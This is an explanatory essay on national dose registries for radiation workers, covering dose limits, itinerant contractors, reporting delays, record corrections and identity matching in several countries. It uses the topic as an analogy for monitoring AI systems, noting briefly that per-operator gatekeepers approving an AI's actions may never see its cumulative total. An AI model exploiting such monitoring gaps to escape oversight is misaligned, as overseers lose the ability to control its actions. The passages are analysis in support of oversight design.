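# National dose registries for radiation workers, and what they teach about tracking an AI system's actions across operators

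## Why dose has to be added up per person, not per workplace

A national dose registry is a central database of the radiation doses that individual workers receive in their jobs. Nuclear power plants, hospitals, mines, research laboratories and industrial inspection firms all employ people who work near radiation sources, and the law limits how much radiation each person may receive in a year. Employers track each worker's dose, usually with a small measuring device that the worker wears. The registry combines the results from many employers into one file per person and adds them up.

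Dose has to be added up per person because the legal cap applies to the person. The EU's (2013) directive on basic safety standards for radiation applies the cap to the sum of a worker's yearly exposures from all authorised practices, where a "practice" is any planned activity that can expose people to a radiation source. Each site measures only the dose a worker receives there, so its figure equals the legal total for someone who spends the whole year at that site but covers only part of it for someone who works at five plants.

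### What dose is and how employers measure it

Dose is the amount of radiation a person has received. The physical starting point is absorbed dose: the energy that radiation deposits in tissue, divided by the mass of the tissue. Its unit is the gray, which is one joule per kilogram. Energy alone is a poor guide to harm, though. Some kinds of radiation do more biological damage than others for the same energy, and some organs are more prone to radiation-induced cancer than others. Specialists therefore apply two sets of weights. In the IAEA's *Occupational Radiation Protection*, a 2018 safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency that goes by the number GSG-7, the calculation runs:

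$$E = \sum_T w_T \sum_R w_R \, D_{T,R}$$

Here D is the average absorbed dose in tissue T from radiation of type R, w_R is the weight for that type of radiation, and w_T is the weight for that tissue. The inner sum gives the "equivalent dose" to a single tissue. The outer sum combines all the tissues into one figure, the effective dose E, measured in sieverts (Sv) or, at the levels workers normally receive, millisieverts (mSv). American rules use an older unit, the rem, which equals 10 mSv. When people in the field refer simply to a worker's "dose", they usually mean effective dose.

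Suppose gamma rays deliver 10 milligrays to a worker's thyroid and nothing to the rest of the body. Gamma rays have a weight of 1, so the equivalent dose to the thyroid is 10 mSv. The thyroid has a tissue weight of 0.04, so the effective dose is 0.4 mSv. The worker's overall risk is about the same as if 0.4 mSv had been spread evenly over the whole body. This conversion makes it possible to add up unlike exposures in millisieverts, such as those from a shift beside a reactor pipe, an afternoon of X-ray procedures in a hospital and a lungful of uranium dust.

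Nobody can measure effective dose directly, so the worker wears a dosimeter, or badge, which a specialised laboratory (a dosimetry service) reads. For penetrating radiation, the reading estimates the dose 10 millimetres below a given point on the body, which in most workplaces is a reasonable stand-in for effective dose. A badge cannot register radioactive material that the worker has breathed in or swallowed, so the laboratory measures the radioactivity in the body or in excretion samples and estimates the intake from that. Such material can irradiate the body for years. For adult workers, by convention, all the dose it will deliver over the next 50 years is counted in the year of the intake. A worker's dose for a year is this internal dose plus the external dose estimated from the badge.

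### Why the total counts

Radiation can injure tissue and cause cancer. Tissue injuries appear only above a threshold dose, so a limit set below the threshold prevents them. For cancer, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian uses of radioactive material, has assumed since 1991 that the probability rises in a straight line with dose and that no dose is too small to add some risk. Under this assumption, called the linear no-threshold model, 6 mSv adds the same risk whether it is a worker's first exposure of the year or the fourth, and four such doses carry the same risk as a single dose of 24 mSv, no matter whose equipment delivered them. The evidence for the model comes mainly from people who received high doses, such as the atomic bomb survivors. At low doses, any effect is too small to distinguish from the ordinary cancer rate. The NRC noted in a proposed rule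 of July 2026 that about 20 percent of Americans can expect to die of solid cancers anyway. The NRC also considers it likely that cells adapt to small doses. If the body fully repaired the damage from one job before the next began, adding the doses would overstate the risk. However, nobody has established a threshold, and regulators continue to limit the total dose.

### Limits, constraints and ALARA

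A dose limit is the legal maximum for one person over a stated period, whoever caused the dose. Under the international standard, which the IAEA reproduces in GSG-7, a worker may receive no more than an average of 20 mSv a year over five consecutive years (100 mSv in total), and no more than 50 mSv in any single year. The averaging lets a worker exceed 20 mSv in some years for jobs such as planned maintenance at nuclear power plants and certain work in uranium mines, but it is not meant for everyday use. When someone receives more than 20 mSv in a year but less than 50, management should review whether the dose was avoidable, consider restricting that person's further exposure to keep the five-year total under 100 mSv, and notify the regulator.

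EU law is tighter, with a limit of 20 mSv in any single year. A national authority may authorise up to 50 mSv in a year only in special circumstances, and only if the average over any five consecutive years does not exceed 20 mSv. The EU explained in the preamble to its directive that it saw no further need for routine averaging.

The United States allows considerably more. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Occupational dose limits for adults* sets a limit of 5 rem (50 mSv) a year with no five-year average, so an American worker could lawfully receive 250 mSv over five years, two and a half times the international maximum. The international 20 mSv figure comes from a recommendation by the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of specialists that had previously recommended 50 mSv a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to follow the reduction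 in 1991, citing its regulatory experience, and in 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff recommendation to begin work towards a lower limit. The American limit still applies to a worker's total dose across employers. A licensee (an organisation authorised to use radioactive material) must subtract from a worker's allowance for the year any dose the worker received that year while employed by anyone else.

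A dose constraint, like a dose limit, is a number of millisieverts per person, but it is used for planning. The organisation running a site sets it in advance for a particular source, task or group of tasks, always below the dose limit, and uses it to compare possible ways of doing a job. Planners should normally drop any plan that would give somebody more than the constraint. If a worker still exceeds it, neither the worker nor the site has broken the law, although the result may prompt a review. The EU similarly describes the occupational constraint as an operational tool that the site's operator establishes under the general supervision of the authorities.

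Below the constraint, a third rule applies: ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable". It obliges a site to keep down the size of individual doses, the number of people who receive them and the likelihood of exposure, as far as is reasonable given economic and social factors. (The NRC proposed in July 2026 to drop ALARA from its regulations while leaving the dose limits alone, as McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reported.)

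Suppose a plant has to replace a valve in a radioactive system and sets a constraint of 8 mSv per person for the job. The planners reject one method because it would give the fitter 10 mSv. Two others would give 7 mSv and 5 mSv. Under ALARA, the plant should choose the 5 mSv method unless the extra shielding it needs costs far more than the dose reduction is worth. The plant can make these decisions from what it knows about the valve and the radiation around it. But it can't tell from that whether the fitter may do the job at all, because the dose limit also covers any dose the fitter received elsewhere this year, and the plant can't determine that figure on its own.

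### Workers who move between sites

This is a practical problem for itinerant workers. The IAEA's GSG-7 defines them as people who work at various locations, in areas set apart because of radiation, and are not employed by the management of the facility where they are working. They may be self-employed or work for a contractor or subcontractor. The EU uses the term "outside worker" regardless of how many places the person works at, so a contractor's employee who has spent ten years at the same plant counts as one. American reports use "transient" for a worker whom employers monitored at more than one site in a year.

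The IAEA's examples come from many trades. Maintenance crews and inspectors travel between nuclear power plants. Industrial radiographers take X-ray machines or sealed radioactive sources to other companies' premises to check pipes and welds for cracks. Specialist firms remove scale from inside pipes and vessels, transport radioactive waste, or change the sources at irradiation facilities. Others install and service medical equipment, or dismantle old facilities. Doctors and other medical staff also count if they work in the radiation areas of several hospitals or clinics that their employer does not run. Cleaners count too, and many of them will know very little about radiation.

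Nuclear maintenance crews are the clearest case. A power reactor runs for long stretches, then shuts down for a planned outage, when the plant refuels it and does inspections and repairs that are impossible or impractical while it is running. The work needs far more people than the permanent staff, but only for weeks, so the plant brings in contractors. It also takes people close to, and sometimes inside, equipment that nobody approaches during operation. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* mentions maintenance periods as a time when exposure may be higher. When the outage ends, the same contractors may go on to another plant, as the IAEA has pointed out. A permanent employee might go through one outage in a year, while a specialist contractor can go through several and spends a much larger share of the year in the conditions that give the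 most dose.

### Whose source, and whose records

An itinerant worker's employer and the organisation that runs the site always both have duties towards the worker. How those duties divide depends on who controls the radiation source, and the IAEA distinguishes three situations in GSG-7.

The site often owns the radiation source. When a fitter or cleaner from an outside firm enters a nuclear plant, the plant holds the licence and the firm only employs the worker. The plant must protect these workers as well as it protects its own staff. Either the plant issues them badges and has the badges assessed when the work is finished, or the outside firm arranges the monitoring itself. The contract should specify which, and if the plant measures the doses, it should give the results to the workers and their employer.

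In industrial radiography, the roles are often reversed. A crew brings its own source to a chemical plant, so the contractor is the licensee and the plant is only an employer, whose staff the crew must keep at a safe distance behind a barrier. The plant's managers may have no expertise in radiation. They should ask for the crew's written procedures and refuse the work if these are inadequate, but they may well have no system for recording doses.

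Sometimes both organisations on a job have sources of radiation. When a radiographer checks welds in a nuclear plant, next to pipework that gives off radiation, the plant and the radiographer's employer can each expose the other's workers. They have to agree where to put the barrier, given that the pipework has already raised the dose rate, and consider whether the radiographer's source will set off the plant's fixed alarms. The radiographer's badge records the radiation from the pipework and the source as a single total.

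One person can pass through all of these situations in a few months. A radiographer's own firm might hold the readings from one job and a power plant the readings from the next, depending on the contract for each job. Anyone working out the radiographer's total dose for the year first has to find out who holds each set of readings.

### Passing the limit when no site has gone over its plan

The IAEA says in paragraph 6.27 of GSG-7 that itinerant workers may build up doses that approach or exceed the annual limit as they move between facilities, even if nobody exceeds the dose constraint at any of them.

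Suppose a contractor works at four sites in one calendar year, hired by a different firm each time. Each site sets a constraint of 8 mSv for the job and keeps the contractor's dose to 6 mSv.

| Site | Constraint (mSv) | Dose received there (mSv) | Total for the year (mSv) | Left under a 20 mSv limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 18 | 2 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 24 | none; 4 over |

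Every site did better than its plan, and site D, where the contractor went over the limit, did exactly as well as site A. If site D's managers had known about the earlier 18 mSv, they would have seen that the contractor had room for only 2 mSv more and that a 6 mSv job should go to somebody else. But their file on the contractor started at zero, and the four firms that supplied the contractor each had a record of only 6 mSv. If one firm had employed the contractor all year and collected the results from every site, its records would have shown the problem. The IAEA does make an itinerant worker's employer responsible for keeping the dose record up to date, but this works only while the worker stays with one employer. A self-employed contractor, who legally counts as both employer and worker, has to keep the record personally.

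The legal status of the contractor's 24 mSv depends on the country. In the EU, it exceeds the annual limit unless the authorities approved a higher dose beforehand. The international standard permits it in a single year, but it should lead to a review and a notice to the regulator, and neither will happen if nobody has added up the doses. Four such years would total 96 mSv, leaving the contractor 4 mSv for the fifth. In the United States, 24 mSv is 2.4 rem, less than half the annual limit of 5 rem. The contractor could still exceed that limit, but only on the ninth such job.

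Setting lower constraints at each site helps, but it cannot replace knowing how much dose a particular person has already received. The IAEA advises choosing constraints so that workers exposed to several sources stay within the limit. In this example a constraint of 5 mSv would have been enough, since four sites at 5 mSv each add up to 20 mSv. For someone who visits eight sites, it would have to be 2.5 mSv. But a site sets its constraint before the work begins, and it generally cannot know how many other sites a visitor has been to or will go to that year. A constraint tight enough for the most mobile contractor would also rule out ways of working that are acceptable for people who never leave the site.

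For this reason the IAEA recommends tracking itinerant workers' doses over long periods and having an up-to-date record ready before work starts at the next site, either from a central database or from a document the worker carries. The IAEA has acknowledged that mobile workers' cumulative exposure sometimes goes untracked, and it encourages all member states to set up a national registry. The record affects the worker's livelihood as well as their health, since a contractor who has 2 mSv left in June may have trouble finding work until January. Under GSG-7, regulators should make sure that people close to the limit do not lose their right to work.

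The same question arises when different organisations approve an AI system's actions one by one and none of them sees the total. Each organisation uses its own gatekeeper, a separate system that checks a proposed action before the AI carries it out.

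## From the dosimeter to a running total in a central registry

Canada has kept a central file of radiation workers' doses since 1951. Health Canada's *National Dose Registry* puts the number of people in it at about one million, including more than 170,000 current workers. They work in nuclear power plants, uranium mines, hospitals, dental offices and elsewhere. A 2006 edition put the number at just over half a million. The registry follows people for life, so it keeps the files of those who have left radiation work.

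International safety requirements, which the IAEA's *National Dose Registry* (2019) summarises, do not require a central registry; the regulator, a state registry, or the employer or licensee may keep the records. In Canada, a licensee has to keep its own dose records for only five years after collecting the information, so the national registry may be the only place that still has a complete dose record for someone with a forty-year career.

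### One reading from start to finish

Suppose a Canadian nuclear plant hires an instrument technician. The Government of Canada's *Radiation Protection Regulations* (2000) require the plant to use a licensed dosimetry service if the technician has a reasonable probability of receiving more than 5 mSv in the year, or more than 50 mSv to the skin, hands or feet. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the country's nuclear regulator, licenses these services. Below those levels, the plant may measure the dose in some other way, or estimate it if measuring would take more effort than the result justifies.

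This threshold affects what the registry receives, because the licensed services are the ones who must file doses with it. A contractor could receive 4 mSv at each of several sites, and if every site considered only its own job, none would have to use a licensed service and nobody would have to file anything.

The technician's plant expects the technician's dose to exceed 5 mSv, so it signs the technician up with a dosimetry service and supplies the personal details that the regulations list. Incomplete paperwork can stop the process before anyone has worn a badge. The federal service, National Dosimetry Services, warns in its *New Users' Registration Form* (2022) that it will not register a user whose details are incomplete or send that person's records to the registry. It also asks for full legal names, not nicknames or short forms.

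The service then prepares a badge. Health Canada's *The Journey of a Dosimeter* (2023) describes this work at the federal service, which has nearly 13,000 client organisations and handles more than 600,000 dosimeters a year for over 100,000 workers. Machines assemble and label the badges, and a barcode links each one to a worker in the database. The service ships them at the start of each wearing period, which usually lasts three months but is shorter for high-risk occupations.

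For those three months, the technician wears the badge on the trunk, between the waist and the shoulders, wherever exposure is likely to be highest. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Dosimetry, Volume I* (2021) advises storing it between shifts where radiation is as low as possible, next to a "control" dosimeter of the same type that nobody wears. Both badges pick up natural background radiation and travel back to the laboratory together, so the control shows how much of the technician's reading came from storage and transport. The Commission also advises wearing or carrying the badge through airport security, because the baggage scanner would add a dose that the technician never received.

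At the end of the period, the plant sends the badges back and the service reads them. The federal service uses optically stimulated luminescence. The detector material stores some of the radiation's energy and releases it as a blue glow when the laboratory shines light on it, with a brighter glow for a larger dose. The laboratory can read the badge again if the result looks odd. An older and still common type, the thermoluminescent dosimeter, releases its energy when heated and can be read only once.

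Technologists then subtract the natural background from the badge reading to get the dose from work. If the technician's badge shows 0.9 mSv and the control shows 0.2 mSv, the dose from work is 0.7 mSv. Health Canada's *Guide de démarrage rapide* (2017), a quick-start guide for clients, explains that the service checks the result, posts an exposure report to the plant, and then sends the dose to the registry. The registry adds the 0.7 mSv to the technician's file.

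Sometimes a technician loses or damages a badge, or leaves it beside a source overnight, so it can't provide a usable reading. The plant should then investigate, talking to the technician and the dosimetry service, and issue a replacement. It may also need to request a change to the dose on record. If the technician was also wearing an electronic dosimeter, its reading is one possible substitute for the badge reading.

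### How long the total lags behind the worker

If the technician receives 12 mSv on 5 January and the wearing period runs until 31 March, there cannot be an official reading until April, twelve weeks after the exposure. Posting the dosimeter back, processing it in the laboratory and filing the result add further delay. The regulations set no common interval for filing with the registry, and each dosimetry service follows the frequency in its licence.

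Faster reporting shortens only the wait after a badge reaches the laboratory. In England, the dosimetry service at University Hospitals Birmingham reports every week on the doses it has read in the previous seven days, but if a worker wears a badge for three months, the employer still can't learn the dose until those months are over. The weekly report also lists unreturned badges in a separate table, so an employer can tell a worker who received no dose from one whose dose is unknown.

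Nuclear plants and radiographers cover the gap with direct-reading dosimeters, which display the dose as it builds up and can sound an alarm at a preset level. The Commission recommends one wherever radiation levels could unexpectedly rise tenfold or more. A plant with these devices would know about the 12 mSv the same day. But sites use them mainly to control work in progress, and the dose in a worker's official record normally comes from the slower badge. One reason for caution is that electronic dosimeters built around a Geiger-Müller tube can read well below the true value in very intense radiation, above about 100 mSv an hour.

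The registry's running total is therefore reliable for last year but usually out of date for last month. This hardly matters for a worker who stays at one plant, because that plant has the daily readings, but the next plant on a contractor's route does not have them.

### What a dose record contains

For a long time each country chose its own format. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a common one, ISO 24426, in December 2023. According to its scope statement, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Radiological protection*, a typical national register contains personal, employment and dosimetric data. The standard provides shared lists of industries and occupations and defines the dose types. It covers effective dose from external radiation, radioactive material inside the body, radon, and the cosmic radiation that aircrew receive, and treats equivalent dose separately.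 An annex gives an example of a dose record.

Canada's legal list of fields fits the same three groups. The entries on the right are for the imaginary technician.

| Kind of data | Field that the dosimetry service files | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Given names, surname, any previous surname | Marie Anne Roy, formerly Gagnon |
| Personal | Social Insurance Number | a government-issued number |
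| Personal | Gender | female |
| Personal | Date, province and country of birth | 3 May 1988, Quebec, Canada |
| Employment | Job category | instrument technician |
| Dosimetric | Effective dose | 0.7 mSv |
| Dosimetric | Equivalent dose | 0.8 mSv to the skin |
| Dosimetric | Exposure to radon progeny | none |

Radon progeny are the radioactive products that form when radon gas decays, and they matter mostly to miners, who breathe them in. The legal list doesn't include the employer or the dates of exposure, but the registry has to hold both, since Health Canada's *Dose History Summary (DHS) Request Form* describes histories that group doses by type, year and employer.

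ISO wrote its standard because national statistics were often not comparable. Two registries could follow it exactly and still update their totals on very different schedules. The standard also allows a "recording level", a dose set by the regulator below which a result need not go into a worker's record.

### When the total passes a limit

Canada's dose limits for nuclear energy workers are 50 mSv in one year and 100 mSv in five. A licensee that learns someone may have exceeded either limit must tell that person and the Commission immediately. It must take the worker off any work likely to add to the dose, investigate the cause, act to prevent a recurrence, and report to the Commission within 21 days, even if the investigation is unfinished. The Commission may attach conditions when it authorises the worker's return.

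All of this depends on the licensee finding out. Suppose a contractor receives 30 mSv at one plant in spring and 25 mSv at another in autumn. The year's total is 55 mSv, but neither plant has measured a dose close to the 50 mSv limit. The registry may be the first place where the two doses appear together. Health Canada informs the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission of any record showing that a nuclear energy worker has exceeded a limit, and the Commission can then make sure that the licensees act.

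The notice comes after the contractor has already received the last 5 mSv, and may come months later because of delays in the data. Canadian licences can also set "action levels", lower values that, when reached, oblige the licensee to investigate and notify the Commission. These are meant to detect a loss of control in one licensee's own protection programme, so the contractor's total could exceed the limit while two well-run plants both stayed below their action levels.

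The contractor from the earlier example, who received 24 mSv in one year, would trigger a Canadian notice only in the fifth such year, and only if all five fell within the same five-year period.

### Correcting a dose on file

Readings are sometimes wrong. A badge left in a jacket next to a radioactive source records a dose its owner never received, and unless somebody corrects the record, that dose can keep the owner off work for months. But a correction can also hide a real breach. The employer wants to avoid an investigation and the worker wants to keep working, so both may have reason to prefer the lower number.

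For this reason, the Commission decides in Canada whether to change a recorded dose. A nuclear licensee first investigates, then sends the Commission a report and a request form with the badge's serial number, the wearing period and the proposed new dose. The worker signs a declaration on the form. If the Commission approves the change, it sends the form to the dosimetry service, with copies to the worker, the licensee and the registry. The service then officially notifies the registry. The Commission sometimes accepts a request without the worker's signature, for example when the licensee has made every effort to find the worker and failed. If a fault affected many people, the licensee can submit a single table instead of separate forms.

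X-ray workers outside the nuclear industry go through a similar process with the federal, provincial or territorial authority that regulates them. Under the Federal Provincial Territorial Radiation Protection Committee's *Guidelines for Making Changes to Dose-Related Information in the National Dose Registry* (2006), that authority can approve a higher or lower dose than the one requested, and the employer or the worker can appeal.

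Dosimetry services can correct their own processing errors without asking the regulator, but they must log every change they make to dose data, before or after it reaches the registry, and keep the log indefinitely for inspectors. They must also give the employer the final figures.

One weakness in the committee's procedure is that corrections to a name, identity number, employer or wearing period do not need the regulator's approval, because they do not count as changes to dose information. The committee wanted to avoid burdening regulators with trivial requests, and most such corrections probably are trivial. But changing an identity number can move a dose to another person's file, and changing a wearing period can move it to another year. Either correction changes someone's running total without altering any figure in millisieverts.

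### The web portal

Workers used to request their dose history by post or fax, and the registry usually took up to 10 working days to process a routine request. Current or prospective employers could also request the history with the worker's written consent.

Health Canada has opened a web portal where workers can immediately view and download their dose histories. It keeps paper forms for exceptional cases and tells employers to get dose records from the employees themselves. The regulations already required nuclear energy workers to give a licensee, on request, their dose record for the current one-year and five-year periods.

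For most people this is better. Two weeks is a long wait when a job starts on Monday, and workers no longer need an employer's help to see what the registry holds. But the portal doesn't shorten the earlier delays. It shows the registry's current contents, which don't include a dose that is still in a badge, in the post or waiting for the next filing.

The change also means that an employer normally gets the dose history from the worker, who stands to lose work if the total is too high. Previously the registry could send it to the employer directly. Most workers will provide an accurate history, since they are the ones exposed to the radiation. But an employer who wants to guard against a missing page or an old download has to see the current version, perhaps by asking the worker to open the portal on the spot.

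### Two ways to count five years

The annual limit is simple to check because everyone agrees when a year begins. Checking the five-year limit requires choosing which five years to add up, and the Canadian registry does this in one of two ways, depending on which request form an employer uses.

The general form uses a rolling total of the previous five calendar years, so every January the oldest year drops out and the year that has just ended is added. The other form follows Canada's nuclear regulations, which define a five-year dosimetry period as a fixed block. The first block began on 1 January 2001, the year after the regulations took effect, so later blocks include 2021–2025 and 2026–2030.

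Take a worker who received nothing from 2021 to 2023, and then 45 mSv in each of the next three years.

| Year | Dose that year (mSv) | Total in the fixed block (mSv) | Total over five calendar years (mSv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 2025 | 45 | 90 | 90 |
| 2026 | 45 | 45, in a new block | 135 |

(The last column assumes no dose before 2021.)

No year exceeds 50 mSv, and neither block exceeds 100 mSv, so the worker has stayed within Canadian law. An employer who requested the general form in January 2027 would still see a correct total of 135 mSv for 2022–2026.

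The gap can be wider than this. A worker who took 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one block and the first two years of the next would receive 200 mSv in four years without breaking either limit. That is also the most the rules allow over any five consecutive years, which can span at most two blocks of 100 mSv each. In the EU, the limit is 100 mSv over any five consecutive years.

Fixed blocks do have practical advantages. All workers share the same dates, and the remaining allowance is easy to work out. They also restrict a worker less after two years of high doses. If the worker received a total of 90 mSv in 2024 and 2025, a rolling limit of 100 mSv would leave 10 mSv for 2026, 2027 and 2028 combined, which might mean three years without specialist work. Under the fixed blocks, a new allowance of 100 mSv begins on 1 January 2026, although nothing in the linear no-threshold model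 justifies the reset.

Badge-wearing periods don't always end on 31 December, so the regulations let a licensee lengthen or shorten a dosimetry period by up to two weeks to match them. A plant that changes its badges on 22 December 2025, for example, can end the old year on 21 December, so that the whole dose on the new badge counts towards 2026 and the new five-year block. On the general form, however, a dose belongs to the year in which monitoring started, which for this badge is 2025. The two histories could then differ on the year of a single reading as well as on the total.

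The forms also differ in how far back they go. The general version gives the worker's entire dose history, while the version for the nuclear regulations starts in 2001. The shorter history is enough to check the current limit, but anyone seeking compensation for a cancer that may have been caused by work in the 1980s would need the full one.

### Australia's register

Australia built its system mostly by invitation. The Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Agency (ARPANSA) runs the Australian National Radiation Dose Register, which contains records for about 72,000 people. Most come from uranium and mineral sands operations, government bodies and research institutions, with some from veterinary and medical practices.

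To take part, an employer registers, signs a service agreement and uploads a data file. The register receives dose data every quarter, and ARPANSA alerts employers if one of their workers exceeds a dose limit. The service is free, and ARPANSA presents it as a way for employers to meet their existing record-keeping duties.

In Canada, the laboratory that reads a worker's badge submits the dose to the registry, but in Australia the reading goes through the employer first, which adds a step where someone can forget a worker or mistype a number. The Australian system automatically rejects files that contain errors or do not meet its requirements, and the employer has to fix and resubmit them. ARPANSA does not check the dose calculations or alter the data, however, so a wrong but plausible number would probably get through.

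Since a 2017 amendment to the federal radiation regulations, Commonwealth (federal government) organisations have had to submit their dose records. The four that submit most are the national nuclear science organisation, the national research agency CSIRO, the Australian National University and ARPANSA itself. ARPANSA says the register also covers every licensed uranium operator, with records for operations since 2011, but it mentions a legal duty to submit records for Commonwealth organisations only. Employers outside these groups, such as hospitals and industrial firms, can choose to join.

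ARPANSA's *The Australian National Radiation Dose Register* calls the register the approved central record-keeping agency, under the national code RPS C-1, for all occupationally exposed workers in the country. The register does not yet include all of these workers, and ARPANSA still describes their inclusion as its ultimate goal.

The doses recorded in the register are low. ARPANSA (2025) reported that 80 percent of workers received less than 1 mSv in 2024 and 98 percent less than 3 mSv. The highest dose was 5.17 mSv, about a quarter of the Australian limit of 20 mSv a year. These figures are good evidence about uranium miners and federal laboratories, but much weaker evidence about a contractor who spends half the year with employers outside the register, because that person's file would show a low total with no sign that anything was missing.

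The Australian totals also omit small doses, because the register stores anything below the minimum reporting threshold as zero. If the threshold were 0.1 mSv, a worker who received 0.09 mSv every quarter would have a recorded yearly total of 0 instead of 0.36 mSv. The error is far too small to hide a breach of the 20 mSv limit, but ARPANSA acknowledges that it lowers the published averages.

A major upgrade should be ready in early 2027. It will let dosimetry services submit readings directly, as they do in Canada, and give workers, employers and regulators online access to the records. Workers should benefit most where the badge measures nearly all of their dose, as it does for many hospital staff. For Australian uranium miners, a badge that measures only external radiation has captured roughly half of the dose since 2020. Inhaled radon progeny have contributed about as much as external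 gamma radiation, and inhaled dust has added a small amount. Mines will still have to assess and report these inhaled doses. The upgrade also won't, by itself, require more employers to take part.

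## Matching dose records to the right person

A registry has to add each dose it receives to the right person's file. Software usually finds the file by comparing identifying details on the new record with those already stored. The detail, or combination of details, that decides the match is the registry's key. A good key differs from person to person and stays the same throughout a career. If the key is poor, a worker's running total can be wrong even when every badge reading is accurate. AI agents have no obvious equivalent of a good key, since one model can run as thousands of copies.

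### Split and merged records

Marie Roy, the imaginary technician whose dose record appeared earlier, used to be Marie Gagnon. Suppose she works in a country with a limit of 20 mSv a year, where the registry matches records by name and birth date. She receives 12 mSv at one plant as Gagnon, marries in June, and receives 11 mSv at another plant as Roy. Her total for the year is 23 mSv, but the registry has one file for Marie Gagnon with 12 mSv and another for Marie Roy with 11 mSv. Neither dose exceeds the limit, so nobody finds out that her total does.

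The opposite error merges two people's records. Suppose two fitters named Thomas Müller were both born on 14 March 1985. One receives 13 mSv in a year and the other 9 mSv. The registry puts both doses in one file, which now shows 22 mSv. Neither man has exceeded the limit, but both may lose work until somebody separates the records.

Merged files are easier to discover than split ones. An apparent excess dose leads to an investigation, and either Müller can point out that he has never been to one of the plants on the list. But when one worker's doses are split between two files, the moderate totals look like those of two ordinary workers. The discovered errors are therefore a poor guide to how common each kind is.

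A single misfiled reading can also make one worker's recorded dose too low and another's too high. If a registry adds Roy's 11 mSv to the file of a colleague who already has 10 mSv, Roy's file stays at 12 mSv while the colleague's rises to 21 mSv.

When identifying details are unreliable, reducing one error tends to increase the other. If the rule requires an exact match, a clerk who types "Ann" for "Anne" will put the dose in a new file. A more tolerant rule will put it in the right file, but will sometimes merge the records of two people who have similar names and the same birthday.

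### Matching on name, sex and birth date

Two South Korean studies give some idea of how well personal details match workers to their dose records. In *Occupational Radiation Exposure and Validity of National Dosimetry Registry among Korean Interventional Radiologists* (2021), Ko, Kim and colleagues needed the registry doses of 56 doctors who perform procedures guided by live X-ray images. They matched each doctor on name, sex and date of birth, then confirmed the match by job classification and the hospital's name and address. The registry also holds a personal identification number for each worker, but the researchers did not match on it.

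The confirmation step suits hospital doctors, who tend to stay in one place. It would be much less useful for a nuclear contractor, whose employer and site can change several times a year. A different address on the contractor's next record might mean a different person or the same person in a new job.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Data integration of National Dose Registry and survey data using multivariate imputation by chained equations*, tried on a larger scale to link survey answers from diagnostic radiation workers with the same national registry. After dropping one respondent whose birth date was wrong, they had 15,500 people and linked 12,906. The other 2,594, about 17 percent, had no match, either because details such as the name or birth date were incorrect or because the person was not yet in the registry. The researchers do not give a number for each cause, so incorrect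 details account for at most 17 percent, and possibly much less. They matched two people by hand after noticing that their names and birth dates resembled registry entries and comparing the rest of the information.

Kim and colleagues excluded 15 of the registry's 94,394 workers because of mistakes in the date of birth. That is a tiny share, but some mistakes are hard to see. A birth date of 12 March typed as 21 March, for example, looks normal.

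A registry that can't match a dose to a worker still has to store it, whereas a researcher who can't match a respondent loses one person from a study. If the registry opens a new file for the dose, the worker's record is split.

Merges become more likely as a registry grows. Suppose it holds N people of working age, half of them men and half women, with birth dates spread evenly over D days. If a fraction f of them have a particular full name, then a worker with that name can expect to share name, sex and birth date with about

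$$\frac{N f}{2D}$$

other people. Take a name that one person in a thousand has, and birth dates spread over 40 years, or about 14,600 days. With 94,000 people, roughly the size of the Korean registry, the result is 0.003, or a 0.3 percent chance of a double. The BfS, Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection, counted about 422,000 monitored workers in 2023, which would raise the chance to 1.4 percent. Most names are far rarer than this, so the average worker's risk is lower. But a national registry would probably still contain some real doubles.

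### Germany's purpose-made number

Germany used to rely on personal details too. Gerhard Frasch, who ran the German register until he retired in 2015, described the problem in a 2017 conference paper, *Auswirkungen des neuen Strahlenschutzgesetzes auf das Strahlenschutzregister und die berufliche Strahlenüberwachung*. He wrote that the register could lawfully store names, birth dates and a few other descriptive details, which were often incomplete or wrong. Most European countries identified radiation workers by a national personal number or social security number, but German law did not allow this. Frasch thought this restriction especially unfortunate in a country that monitors so many people and tracks their dose over their whole working life.

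The EU's 2013 directive on radiation safety made a unique identifier compulsory, and Germany changed its law. Since 31 December 2018, everyone with an entry in the register, including occupationally exposed workers and holders of a radiation passbook, has needed a radiation protection register number, or SSR number (from *Strahlenschutzregister*). The passbook is a personal document that records the holder's dose history as they move between sites. *Die SSR-Nummer kommt* (2018), a short article published by the German radiation protection association, welcomed the number as a long-overdue end to records being put in the wrong file.

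The BfS issues the SSR number and describes the procedure in *The SSR Number*. The employer's radiation protection supervisor, or someone acting for them, logs in to an encrypted web portal and enters the worker's social security number, names, name at birth, and date and place of birth. The BfS puts the social security number and personal data through an irreversible cryptographic process to produce the SSR number. It then deletes the social security number and sends the employer the SSR number with a certificate, which the employer must pass on to the worker. From then on, the employer uses the SSR number when assigning badges and dealing with the dosimetry service.

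Frasch explained that the calculation always gives the same result for the same social security number. If a worker loses the certificate and a new employer applies again, the office should produce the original number, and the new doses will go into the existing file. If the number were drawn at random, the office would first have to find the worker's earlier entry by name and birth date, which is how the old errors arose.

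### General national numbers

Other countries use numbers that workers already have. In Canada, dosimetry services file the worker's Social Insurance Number. In the United Kingdom, employers supply each worker's National Insurance number, National Health number, name, sex and birth date to a national registry. The government set up the registry in 1976 to study the health of radiation workers, and it includes over 270,000 people, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *National registry for radiation workers* (2026).

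The NRC keeps its dose records in a database, the Radiation Exposure Information and Reporting System (REIRS). According to the NRC's annual report on these records, *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024*, the database files each person's doses under an identification number and an identification type. Recording the type prevents confusion when two people have the same digits on different kinds of document. But it also means a worker who gives one kind of number at one plant and another kind at the next could end up with two files, unless somebody notices.

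| Registry | Details that identify a worker | Where errors are likely |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | SSR number, calculated from the social security number and personal data | a worker whose source number changes |
| Canada | Social Insurance Number, names, birth date and birthplace | a wrong or missing number |
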